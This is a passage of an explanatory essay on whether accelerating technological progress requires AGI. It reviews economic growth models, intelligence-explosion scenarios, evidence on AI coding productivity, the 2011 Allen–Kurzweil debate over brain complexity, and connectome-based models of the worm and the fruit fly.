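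That result requires the weight a to stay constant, which happens only when σ is 1. If research tasks are weak links, extra machine effort adds less and less as it becomes abundant. The effective weight a shrinks, and the runaway stops until machines take over more of what people were doing. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, trace this idea to the economist William Baumol, who explained why services that are hard to make more efficient take up a growing share of spending. They suggest that whatever is essential but hard to improve may limit growth, however good people become at everything else. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses their work to argue that research also has essential steps that are hard to improve, so automating most of it is very different from automating all of it.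 Choosing hypotheses may be one such step. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can test a hypothesis at great speed, but a person still has to decide which one to test.

So partial automation can easily produce a burst of faster progress. For the burst to continue, machines have to keep taking over the tasks that hold research back. They could do that without AGI if those tasks turned out to be few and specialised, but one of them is choosing hypotheses, which doesn't seem very specialised.

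Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They write output as Y = A × K^β, where A is technology, K is capital, and β measures how strongly output responds to capital. If output rises by 1% and people reinvest a fixed share of it, capital eventually rises by 1% too, which raises output by β%. The extra research raises technology, and therefore output, by another λ/φ%. If λ/φ + β is greater than 1, this second rise in output is larger than the first, and growth accelerates. With λ/φ at 0.32, any β above 0.68 is enough. Economists often set β to 1 in such a model, reasoning that a second copy of every factory and worker would double output.

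But that equation includes no human workers. It treats AI workers as capital that investors can buy more of, and so assumes AI that can replace human labour across the economy. The argument is good evidence that AGI, together with capable robots, could cause explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu define as more than 30% a year. It is much weaker evidence about an economy without AGI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and they caution against much confidence in that figure.

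### A century of partial automation

Jones and Tonetti use the history of partial automation to estimate its future. They divided the work of several US industries into tasks and estimated how many of those tasks machines did in each decade. No official statistics record this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to produce the estimates, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that productivity growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower if no further tasks had been automated after 1950. Most of the gain came from handing new tasks to machines that were improving quickly. Growth stayed roughly steady despite this automation.

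Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. In one, machines keep improving relative to people at the pace typical of private business. Growth accelerates, but in 2060 incomes are only 13% above what steady growth would have given. In the other, machines for every kind of work improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040, fast enough to double incomes in under eight years. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which they set at 0.5% a year.

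The faster simulation is the best case I know for rapid change without AGI, because growth reaches about 10% while people are still doing essential work.

 It rests on a large assumption, though, because nursing and plumbing have shown no sign of improving like computer chips.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts much faster growth, at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. Someone who expects machines to do everything within fifteen years won't care much about the value of σ, because it only matters while people still have tasks to do.

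### Where the loop could close

A runaway feedback loop could start in AI research before it starts in the wider economy, because AI research is a small industry that makes its own tools. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes such loops by what AI would have to take over. It measures progress in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

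| Type of explosion | Work that AI must take over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Training new models (months) | About 50% | About 10^12 times |
| AI-technology | The above, plus all research on chips | Making new chips (many months) | About 75% | About 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | The above, plus all labour in building and running chip factories | Building factories (years) | About 90% | About 10^23 times |

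Davidson and colleagues call these chances very rough. They assume that AI has already taken over the work in question, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Their test for acceleration is whether doubling the research input more than doubles the output, which is the same as the runaway condition. For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range extends well to both sides of the threshold of 1, which helps explain their even odds.

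A software explosion requires the fewest abilities from machines. They would have to do everything an AI laboratory's technical staff do, but they could be very bad at law or at comforting a patient. The full-stack explosion is the most likely to accelerate once it begins, but it also needs robots that can mine, build and repair, which is more than AGI requires if AGI is defined by cognitive ability alone. The routes most likely to accelerate are therefore the ones that least qualify as a Singularity without AGI.

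Even a software loop might speed up progress only briefly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, imagine an AI system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI is good at improving. If the system's total compute is the sum of what the two algorithms use, then cutting the first one's share to almost nothing still leaves all of the second's. The second algorithm then limits further progress, just as the cells limited the laboratory. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

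Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research for it to accelerate. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and that it would show up in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and parts of mathematics. Messier work might change little. That would be a sharp speed-up without AGI, though many people outside those fields might not feel it. The narrow system might also discover how to make AI that keeps learning on the job, and the speed-up would then lead to AGI.

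*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model. In that model, when progress starts to amplify itself depends on how the parts of the research process fit together, and needn't coincide with any particular level of machine ability. Fast progress isn't necessarily self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. If organisations share their improvements, the industry can reach that point even though no single company has.

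### Many specialised systems

Two well-known proposals describe how a speed-up might happen without a single general machine. One is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler observes that AI development is a collection of tasks, such as proposing designs, preparing data and running tests. Engineers can build a separate system for each task, and better systems then help to build the next ones. The improvement happens in this development process, where people still choose the goals, so no machine has to rewrite itself. Drexler called the eventual result Comprehensive AI Services, a large set of systems that would each do a bounded job and together could do almost anything, including developing new services on request.

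This removes the need for a single artificial mind, but it may not remove the need for AGI. A set of services that can do nearly all human cognitive work meets the definition of AGI if the whole set counts as one machine, and Drexler himself presented it as a form of general intelligence. A smaller set clearly isn't AGI, but people then have to do the remaining work, including deciding which service to use and noticing when two disagree. The leading companies have also departed somewhat from his picture, mostly by training single broad models and then applying them to specialised jobs.

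Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant maker Open Philanthropy, made the other proposal in a series of blog posts in 2021. He described AI that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, and called it PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He argued that PASTA could make this century the most important in history even if it were narrower than AGI and couldn't, for example, teach children or run a restaurant well.

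Karnofsky's PASTA avoids the weak-link problem by definition, since a system that left an essential research task to people wouldn't qualify. But as with AI research, the work may be so varied that only a general machine could do all of it. If so, PASTA and AGI would arrive at about the same time, and the distinction between them would matter less than Karnofsky hoped.

### Could slow adoption set the pace?

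Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that a laboratory breakthrough would quickly change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both normal and important. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is slow because firms have to retrain staff and reorganise, and because regulators and customers want evidence that a product is safe. Factories gained little from electric power for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades for similar reasons.

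The evidence so far fits this view fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, published in 2026, in which nine out of ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Local opposition can also slow the supply of computing power. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026.

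Slow adoption limits AI companies much less, because they can use a new model before anyone else and don't have to persuade customers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. That shows how fast a laboratory can adopt a tool, but not how much research the tool produces. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that hospitals and banks will adopt AI slowly, and a software loop could still start inside a few AI companies in California.

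### What the measurements show

Programming is the best place to look for AI's effects, because programmers adopted it early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers combined these developers' public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared what happened next.

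The study covered three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that write code alongside the programmer; and agents that work on their own. Using all three raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The effect was much larger for raw code and much smaller for finished products.

| Output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
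|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Requests to merge changes | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Weak links would produce this result, because someone still has to review the code and decide whether the product is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI output and human effort is 0.25, close to the value Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps on four app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

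The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them just as they were starting a burst of work. Matching on earlier activity reduces that problem, and Demirer and colleagues found no such effect when they ran the same test on tools without AI. They couldn't measure quality directly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. A 30% rise in releases is still a large effect for tools this new, but it would be a mistake to expect the economy to grow in step with the number of lines of code.

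An earlier study with a broader sample found a much smaller effect. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on 30 million GitHub commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the record of the study's dataset, this AI use raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Demirer and colleagues measured people who had adopted the tools and included more recent agents.

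Most of the figures for AI research itself come from the companies, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Given the GitHub results, that is weak evidence of how much faster its research is going. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about research with those of its own researchers. Its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. If it holds up, this result is more informative, because choosing what to do next is one of the tasks that people expect to be a bottleneck.

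Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to roughly estimate the runaway condition. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They then split θ into how much the score rises as algorithms improve and how much a higher score adds to research effort.

They estimate that algorithms have been getting three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled, so λ/φ is about 1. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the score. Growth can therefore run away only if each extra point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a model Anthropic had released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point,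 below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only one part of research, so the true number may be well below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period when the effect was growing, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms get ten times as efficient each year when every part of the process is included. Using that figure in their formula, with the rest unchanged, roughly doubles λ/φ and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably also been growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. Their conclusion that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration is the most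 reasonable reading of the data, but one revised estimate could overturn it.

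## Why would AGI have to wait for brain science?

Most of the predictions that give a date depend on AGI, so the sceptical argument rests on its second premise, that AGI requires an understanding of the brain. Good seems to accept this premise in his opening remark about the brain and human thought, but in the rest of his paper he requires much less understanding.

He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a huge artificial neural network. Meaning mattered to its design because the machine would have to handle ordinary language, but he doubted that the designers would need a detailed theory of meaning. If they set the network's parameters correctly and connected it well to its inputs and outputs, it would learn from positive and negative reinforcement. Teaching it would resemble teaching a child, which parents do without a theory of semantics. He expected the designers to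 find the right parameters, and even the right design philosophy, through a mixture of speculation, theory and experiment.

Good also considered simulating a whole person neuron by neuron. Assuming ten billion artificial neurons at ten dollars each, he put the price at a hundred billion dollars, far more than he thought anyone would pay. The modern count of 86 billion neurons would make it nearly nine times as expensive. Good suspected that a full copy might be wasteful anyway. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain has to do a lot of redundant work, and a machine made of reliable parts might manage with far fewer operations.

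Good wanted some idea of how brains learn and expected learning to supply most of the rest. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves thought much more was necessary.

### Faster computers and better software

Allen co-founded Microsoft and later paid for a brain research institute in Seattle. His colleague Greaves was a computer scientist. In October 2011 they published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but denied that it would happen by about 2045. Kurzweil answered in the same magazine a week later. The blogger Al Fin quotes both essays at length in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011).

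"The Singularity Isn't Near" begins with the law of accelerating returns, which it describes as an assertion that past rates of progress can predict future ones. Such laws, it says, "will work until they don't". Kurzweil replies that in thermodynamics, nobody can predict where one molecule of a gas will go, but the properties of the whole gas are highly predictable. He thinks the price of computing is predictable in the same way, even though the work of individual inventors is not. When a technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, he argues that researchers come under pressure to find the next one, and the overall trend continues.

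The comparison shows that unpredictable parts can add up to a predictable whole, but not that technology behaves this way. Physicists can derive the gas laws from the motion of vast numbers of molecules, whereas nobody has derived Kurzweil's law from the behaviour of inventors, who copy one another and compete for the same money. His better evidence is that computing prices kept falling through several changes of technology.

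But Allen and Greaves's main objection would hold even if that trend never ended. Running today's software faster doesn't make it more intelligent. Better software, in their view, "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and scientists had barely begun to develop that understanding.

Kurzweil answered that software improves exponentially too. He cited a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, which described a production-planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. The algorithms alone therefore doubled in speed about once a year.

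That is an impressive gain, but it comes from one problem in one branch of mathematics. The new algorithms also do the same job as the old ones, finding the best plan, only faster. Allen and Greaves were asking for programs that could do things no program of 2011 could do at any speed. A chess program that runs 43,000 times faster still can't hold a conversation. Kurzweil's figure shows that software can improve quickly, which Allen and Greaves hadn't denied.

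### Three places the software could come from

AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, set out the essay's premises as a list in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015). On its reading, the software for human-level AI could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or building something equivalent to a brain from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

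The argument depends less on neuroscience than it first appears to. Building a mind from scratch doesn't require understanding the brain, so Allen and Greaves needed a separate reason to rule out that approach. They argued that AI research seemed far from success and showed no sign of exponential improvement. For example, they wrote that existing programs couldn't infer that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance. A commenter on the forum post *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* thought the two men cared too much about replicating human intelligence, and predicted that by the time a program could make that inference, "Strong AI" (roughly AGI) would probably not be far off. Language models now make such inferences easily, but people still disagree about how far off AGI is.

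The argument also has to hold for all three routes to AGI: understanding the brain, copying it and building from scratch. If each had an independent 30% chance of producing AGI by 2045, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 66%. Allen and Greaves could reply that the chances aren't independent, because a single obstacle, which they called the complexity brake, slows all three.

### The complexity brake

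Allen and Greaves argue that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so every advance reveals more to explain and forces people to revise what they thought they knew. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprints, they conclude that the speed of progress will depend on this slowing effect and on the arrival of "powerful new theories", which don't come on a schedule. Their examples of irregular progress include the discoveries of long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a synapse after heavy use), the cortex's organisation into columns, and the adult brain's ability to rewire itself.

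The brake resembles Thorstad's claim that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. In the growth model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, Allen and Greaves's view amounts to saying that φ is large for brain science. They also concede that the brake won't last forever, because the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys physical laws.

That concession makes the strength of the brake important, but they never estimate it. Suppose that understanding the brain takes a series of major advances, that the first takes a year from October 2011, and that each later one takes 10% longer than the one before. Fifteen advances would be complete in 2043 and sixteen in 2047, so a single additional advance would be enough to miss Kurzweil's date. Thirty would take until about 2176. Nobody knows how many advances are necessary or how quickly they get harder.

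AI Impacts largely agrees. It says Allen's argument contains too little support for anyone to evaluate its central claims, and that evaluating them would require comparable measures of achievement and speed in brain science and in AI. Slow progress and a long way to go don't by themselves imply that AGI will arrive late. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to Kurzweil, who measured the price of computing very carefully but had no similar curve for how well anyone understood the brain.

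### Ten million years of analysis

In *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012), the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who had joined Allen's institute as its chief science officer, tried to show how severe the problem could be. He argued that to understand a living system completely, researchers must probe a large fraction of the interactions among its parts. Those parts differ from one another, so researchers can't treat them as interchangeable, as physicists do with the atoms of an ideal gas.

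Koch counted the possible interactions with Bell numbers, as the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explains in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. The Bell number of n is the number of ways to divide n things into groups. Three things can be divided in five ways: all separate, all together, or as a pair with any one of the three left out. Ten things can be divided in 115,975 ways. Koch estimated that analyzing 2 million neurons in the visual cortex would take about 10 million years, even if technology kept improving exponentially.

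The answer is so large because the Bell number of 2 million has nearly ten million digits. Even if researchers became ten times faster every year, the number they could work through would grow by only one digit a year.

But neuroscientists would never need to examine most of those groupings. Two million neurons form only about 2 trillion pairs, and most of those pairs aren't directly connected, because each neuron has only thousands of synapses. *Understanding complexity in neurodegenerative diseases* shows how much the choice of count matters for the genes in all the cells of a human body. Counting every possible interaction gives a 1 followed by about 2 × 10^19 zeros, while counting only pairs gives about 3 × 10^36, which has just 37 digits.

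Koch suggested a solution to his own problem, based on how engineers understand electronic circuits. They group components into modules, and then they only have to study how the modules interact. If the ten parts in the example are split into two modules of five, each module has 52 possible groupings and the two modules can be grouped in 2 ways, for a total of 106 instead of 115,975. If the brain is modular in this sense, the estimate of ten million years no longer holds.

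Jogalekar thinks the brain probably is modular, but he doubts that anyone will find a complete list of modules soon. Researchers don't know exactly where one module ends and another begins, and the boundaries may shift from moment to moment. Koch's calculation is best read as a warning about one way of studying the brain. It isn't independent support for Allen, because his family foundation funded the work. It also concerns a *complete* understanding of the brain, which AGI may not need.

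### How much design is in a brain?

Kurzweil's answer to the complexity brake also depends on the brain having simple parts that repeat. He estimates that the cortex contains about a billion pattern recognisers with much the same structure. He also points to billions of repeated patterns of neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. If he is right, a neuroscientist who explains one recogniser has also explained much of how the others work.

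But similar anatomy doesn't guarantee similar computation. A few months after the exchange, three Google researchers, Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012), asked in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* whether the cortex's regular structure implies that a single algorithm processes many different inputs, and whether the mind divides into relatively independent units. As the title indicates, neither idea was settled. Kurzweil's argument depends on something like the first, and Koch's proposed way around the problem depends on something like the second.

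Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that this repetition must exist. The genome has about three billion base pairs, or six billion bits, which he rounds to 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so a computer could compress it. He gave the compressed size as 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and as about 50 million in 2010, according to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). The difference hardly matters, because either size is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a list with one target neuron for each of a hundred trillion synapses would need over 400 trillion bytes.

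A brain can have a short design and still be full of unique detail, so Kurzweil isn't justified in concluding that it is "simply impossible" for every circuit in the brain to be unique. A few lines of code can shuffle a pack of cards into a different order every time, because the code specifies a procedure and chance supplies the details. Kurzweil had already described the brain this way in Edge, where he wrote that the genome specifies processes that start with randomness and then organise themselves. He also estimated there that the data on the brain's connections are a million times larger than the information in the genome. Allen and Greaves had written that evolution and environmental factors had refined each circuit individually, and whatever the environment contributes isn't in the genome.

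Biologists had raised a more basic objection the year before, after Kurzweil suggested that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain. The genome takes part in a brain's development but doesn't describe the finished brain. During development, proteins fold, cells migrate and signal to their neighbours, and a body supplies years of experience. A programmer with a perfect copy of the genome would have to simulate all of that or study the resulting brain. The biologist PZ Myers, in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), complained that Kurzweil hadn't explained how anyone would reverse-engineer the brain. He expected "a long hard slog" through physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development.

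Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and the neurologist Steven Novella points out on Skepticblog that both men agreed this was impossible. Kurzweil meant the genome only to show how much complexity there is to find. That argument is sounder, but it doesn't help much in predicting when we will find it, because even a short answer can take a long time to discover. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, but people had watched the planets for thousands of years before he wrote it down.

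The genome argument supports something close to Good's view. If a fairly short specification can produce a brain that learns the rest from experience, perhaps a fairly short program can produce a machine that does the same. Kurzweil himself says that learning adds a great deal of information to a brain and can do the same for AI systems. But the argument is a better reason to try building a learning machine from scratch than to expect a quick explanation of the brain.

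Kurzweil also denied that a whole has to be harder to model than its parts. His example was the pancreas. A detailed model of a single insulin-making islet cell is very complicated. A model of what the whole organ does, mostly releasing insulin and digestive enzymes in the right amounts, is much simpler.

This works for the pancreas because physiologists know what it is for. They can state the range in which blood sugar should stay and check whether a device keeps it there. An insulin pump with a glucose sensor does part of the job without resembling an islet cell. Nobody can state a comparable target for the cortex. Kurzweil does have some mathematical support, since larger networks of very simple model neurons can in principle approximate networks of complicated ones, as Antikythera's *Ourselves* notes. That result guarantees that a suitable simple network exists, but it doesn't show how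 to find it.

### Copying without understanding

Allen and Greaves didn't think copying the brain would avoid the problem. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they imagine writing software to simulate a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough, because the programmers would also need to know how the parts work together. Likewise, a brain scan shows where the neurons are but not how each one responds to its inputs.

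Kurzweil complained that this "mischaracterizes" his proposal. He didn't want to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He wanted researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how the functional modules connect, then use those principles to improve AI. This clarification moves his position closer to theirs, because he now agrees that his plan requires a good deal of understanding, and the disagreement is about how soon it will come. He still objects that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.

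In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon defended the position Kurzweil had disowned. He argued that people can scan and model systems they don't understand. If thought depends on the pattern of the brain and not on its material, a sufficiently detailed model will think, even if its makers understand it no better than people now understand themselves. Scanning was improving exponentially, so he expected such models this century unless experts had misjudged the brain's complexity by many orders of magnitude.

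Cannon accepted that a model must capture how the brain changes over time as well as its structure. He saw no reason why scanners wouldn't eventually record both, mentioned functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), and asked what he was missing. The main problem is scale. fMRI tracks blood flow, which lags behind neural activity by seconds, and each point in its images usually covers many thousands of neurons. Seeing individual synapses takes something like the 61-beam electron microscope that Nautilus describes in neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman's laboratory. But electron microscopes work on thin slices of dead tissue, and no instrument shows every synapse at work in a living human brain.

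He is still right that a copy requires a reliable rule for how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, not an explanation of how the brain remembers or decides. Allen and Greaves don't separate these two kinds of knowledge in their bird example. If programmers had accurate rules for how feathers, muscles and air behave, and enough computing power, the simulated bird might fly without anyone understanding why. Finding the rules for neurons may take a long time, but it is a smaller task than understanding the mind.

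### What evidence would decide it?

To test the complexity brake, neuroscientists would need to measure how much work each new circuit takes to explain. Suppose they explain how one patch of visual cortex computes, then study a patch that handles touch. If most of the explanation carries over and the second patch takes a tenth of the effort, Kurzweil is right about repetition. If the second patch takes as long as the first, or longer, the brake is real. Counting papers or recorded neurons won't settle this, since both counts could keep growing even if no one explained another circuit.

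If AGI had to wait until we understood the brain, we would also need a way to tell when we did. In the blog post *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni bets that a neuroscientist in 2118 will still laugh when asked whether they understand the brain. He could win that bet even if engineers had learned everything they needed for AGI a century earlier.

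Copying allows a more direct test. Researchers could record the activity of an animal's brain, preserve the brain and map its wiring, then build a model from the map and general rules for each type of neuron. If the model predicted the recorded activity well, Cannon's approach would look sound, at least for that animal. If it worked only after they had measured individual synapses in the living brain, the bird objection would stand, and better scans of dead tissue wouldn't be enough. Forecasters could also extrapolate the trend in the price of mapping a cubic millimetre, which was missing from the 2011 exchange.

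A single machine built from scratch would refute the sceptic's second premise if it met the demanding definition of AGI and its designers had used little or nothing from neuroscience, however little anyone knew about the brain. The historian of science Matthew Cobb says of artificial neural networks, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". If he is right, success with those networks would count even more strongly against the premise.

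Failure would be harder to interpret. If AI systems still couldn't form lasting memories after many more years and much more money, they might lack something engineers could learn only from studying the brain, or engineers might just not have found the right method yet. If the solution eventually came from a discovery about synapses, Allen and Greaves would have a strong case, but if engineers found it by trial and error, Good's view would look better.

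## How well is the brain understood today?

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their wiring in 1986. Decades later, that map has not been enough to explain how the worm's nervous system works. The worm crawls, feeds, lays eggs, backs away from danger and can learn to associate a smell with food, but nobody has yet built a model from the map that reproduces all of these behaviours.

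Partial models exist. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of a core set of neurons involved in forward and backward movement. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites a 2024 model by Zhao and colleagues that combines the worm's brain, body and surroundings. To build such models, researchers have to add a lot of information that the map doesn't contain.

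### What the worm's wiring leaves out

The map shows which neurons share synapses and how many they share. It doesn't directly show a connection's strength or its sign (whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron). Modellers often infer the sign from the genes each neuron has switched on, but that can mislead them because many neurons send both kinds of signal. For example, the worm's neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but overall it excites AIY because it also releases another chemical.

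Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured these effects directly. They genetically altered worms so that light could activate any neuron and active neurons glowed more brightly. Then they aimed a laser at one neuron every 30 seconds and watched how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Only 6% passed their strict test for a reliable effect, and many pairs with a direct synapse showed no effect.

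A signal can also travel through several neurons, so a fair comparison has to include indirect routes. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, taking the strengths of the connections from the wiring map and their signs from gene activity. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to do so, but across all pairs its predictions of response size were worse than guessing the average every time. The researchers then used a computer to fit the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any connections to the map. This improved the fit, but it was still poor.

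Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate outside synapses. They release chemicals, including small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. These signals don't appear on a wiring map. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on mutant worms that can't release such chemicals normally, and found 53 pairs in which one neuron reliably affected the other in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. Some of these signals took effect in under a second, about as fast as signals through synapses. The mutants' activity also matched the wiring map somewhat better, though still not well.

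The worms in this experiment were awake but couldn't move, and the genetic changes had made them much less active than normal worms. Some of the mismatch may also come from wrong assumptions in the simulation. And chemicals that spread by diffusion may matter less in a mammal, whose brain is far larger. But the main result doesn't depend on any simulation, because the researchers saw strong effects between neurons with almost no wiring between them. The response between the same two neurons also varied from trial to trial and occasionally changed sign.

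Randi and colleagues also used their measurements to predict which neurons would be active together without stimulation, and did so better than they could from the wiring. Later modellers still struggle to include everything the measurements capture. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, for instance, acknowledges that its simulations leave out signalling outside synapses.

### The fruit fly

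*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a very simple model built from a wiring map of the fruit fly's brain, which has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The model made surprisingly good predictions, given the worm's record and the larger size of the fly's brain.

Each neuron in the model adds up its inputs as a voltage that gradually leaks away, and it fires a pulse if the voltage reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and a prediction of which chemical the first neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the second. The neurons are otherwise identical. Apart from values taken from earlier research, Shiu and colleagues had only one number to adjust, the effect of a single synapse.

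The researchers first activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the real wiring.

Next they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, but 4 of them did. It was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but that figure overstates how well it did. Only 14 types caused extension in living flies, so always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time. Finding 10 of those 14 with one false alarm is more impressive.

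The model also helped correct a mistaken belief that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to weak salt. It predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Both predictions held when Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons in living flies. In a separate circuit, which makes the fly clean its antennae, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensing neurons would barely activate a cell they connect to directly. It also suggested three inhibitory neurons that might explain the weak response.

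Of the 164 predictions tested, 91% were consistent with the experiments, or 84% without the test of 106 types. The model was wrong about some inhibitory cells because its neurons are silent until something activates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. It was also wrong about a cell called Usnea, probably because that cell depends on neuropeptides. The model doesn't include hunger, memory or learning.

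The fly and worm results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a particular cell would respond, in two circuits that biologists already knew well. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly thousands of pairs of neurons across the head would respond, which is much harder to predict. The fly's brain may also divide more neatly into parts. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports small groups of neurons that had little effect on one another in a mathematical model of the wiring. If real fly circuits are that independent, a model can get one right while getting the rest of the brain wrong. According to the paper, experiments on living flies are still needed to find out how far signals spread.

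### Adding a purpose to the wiring

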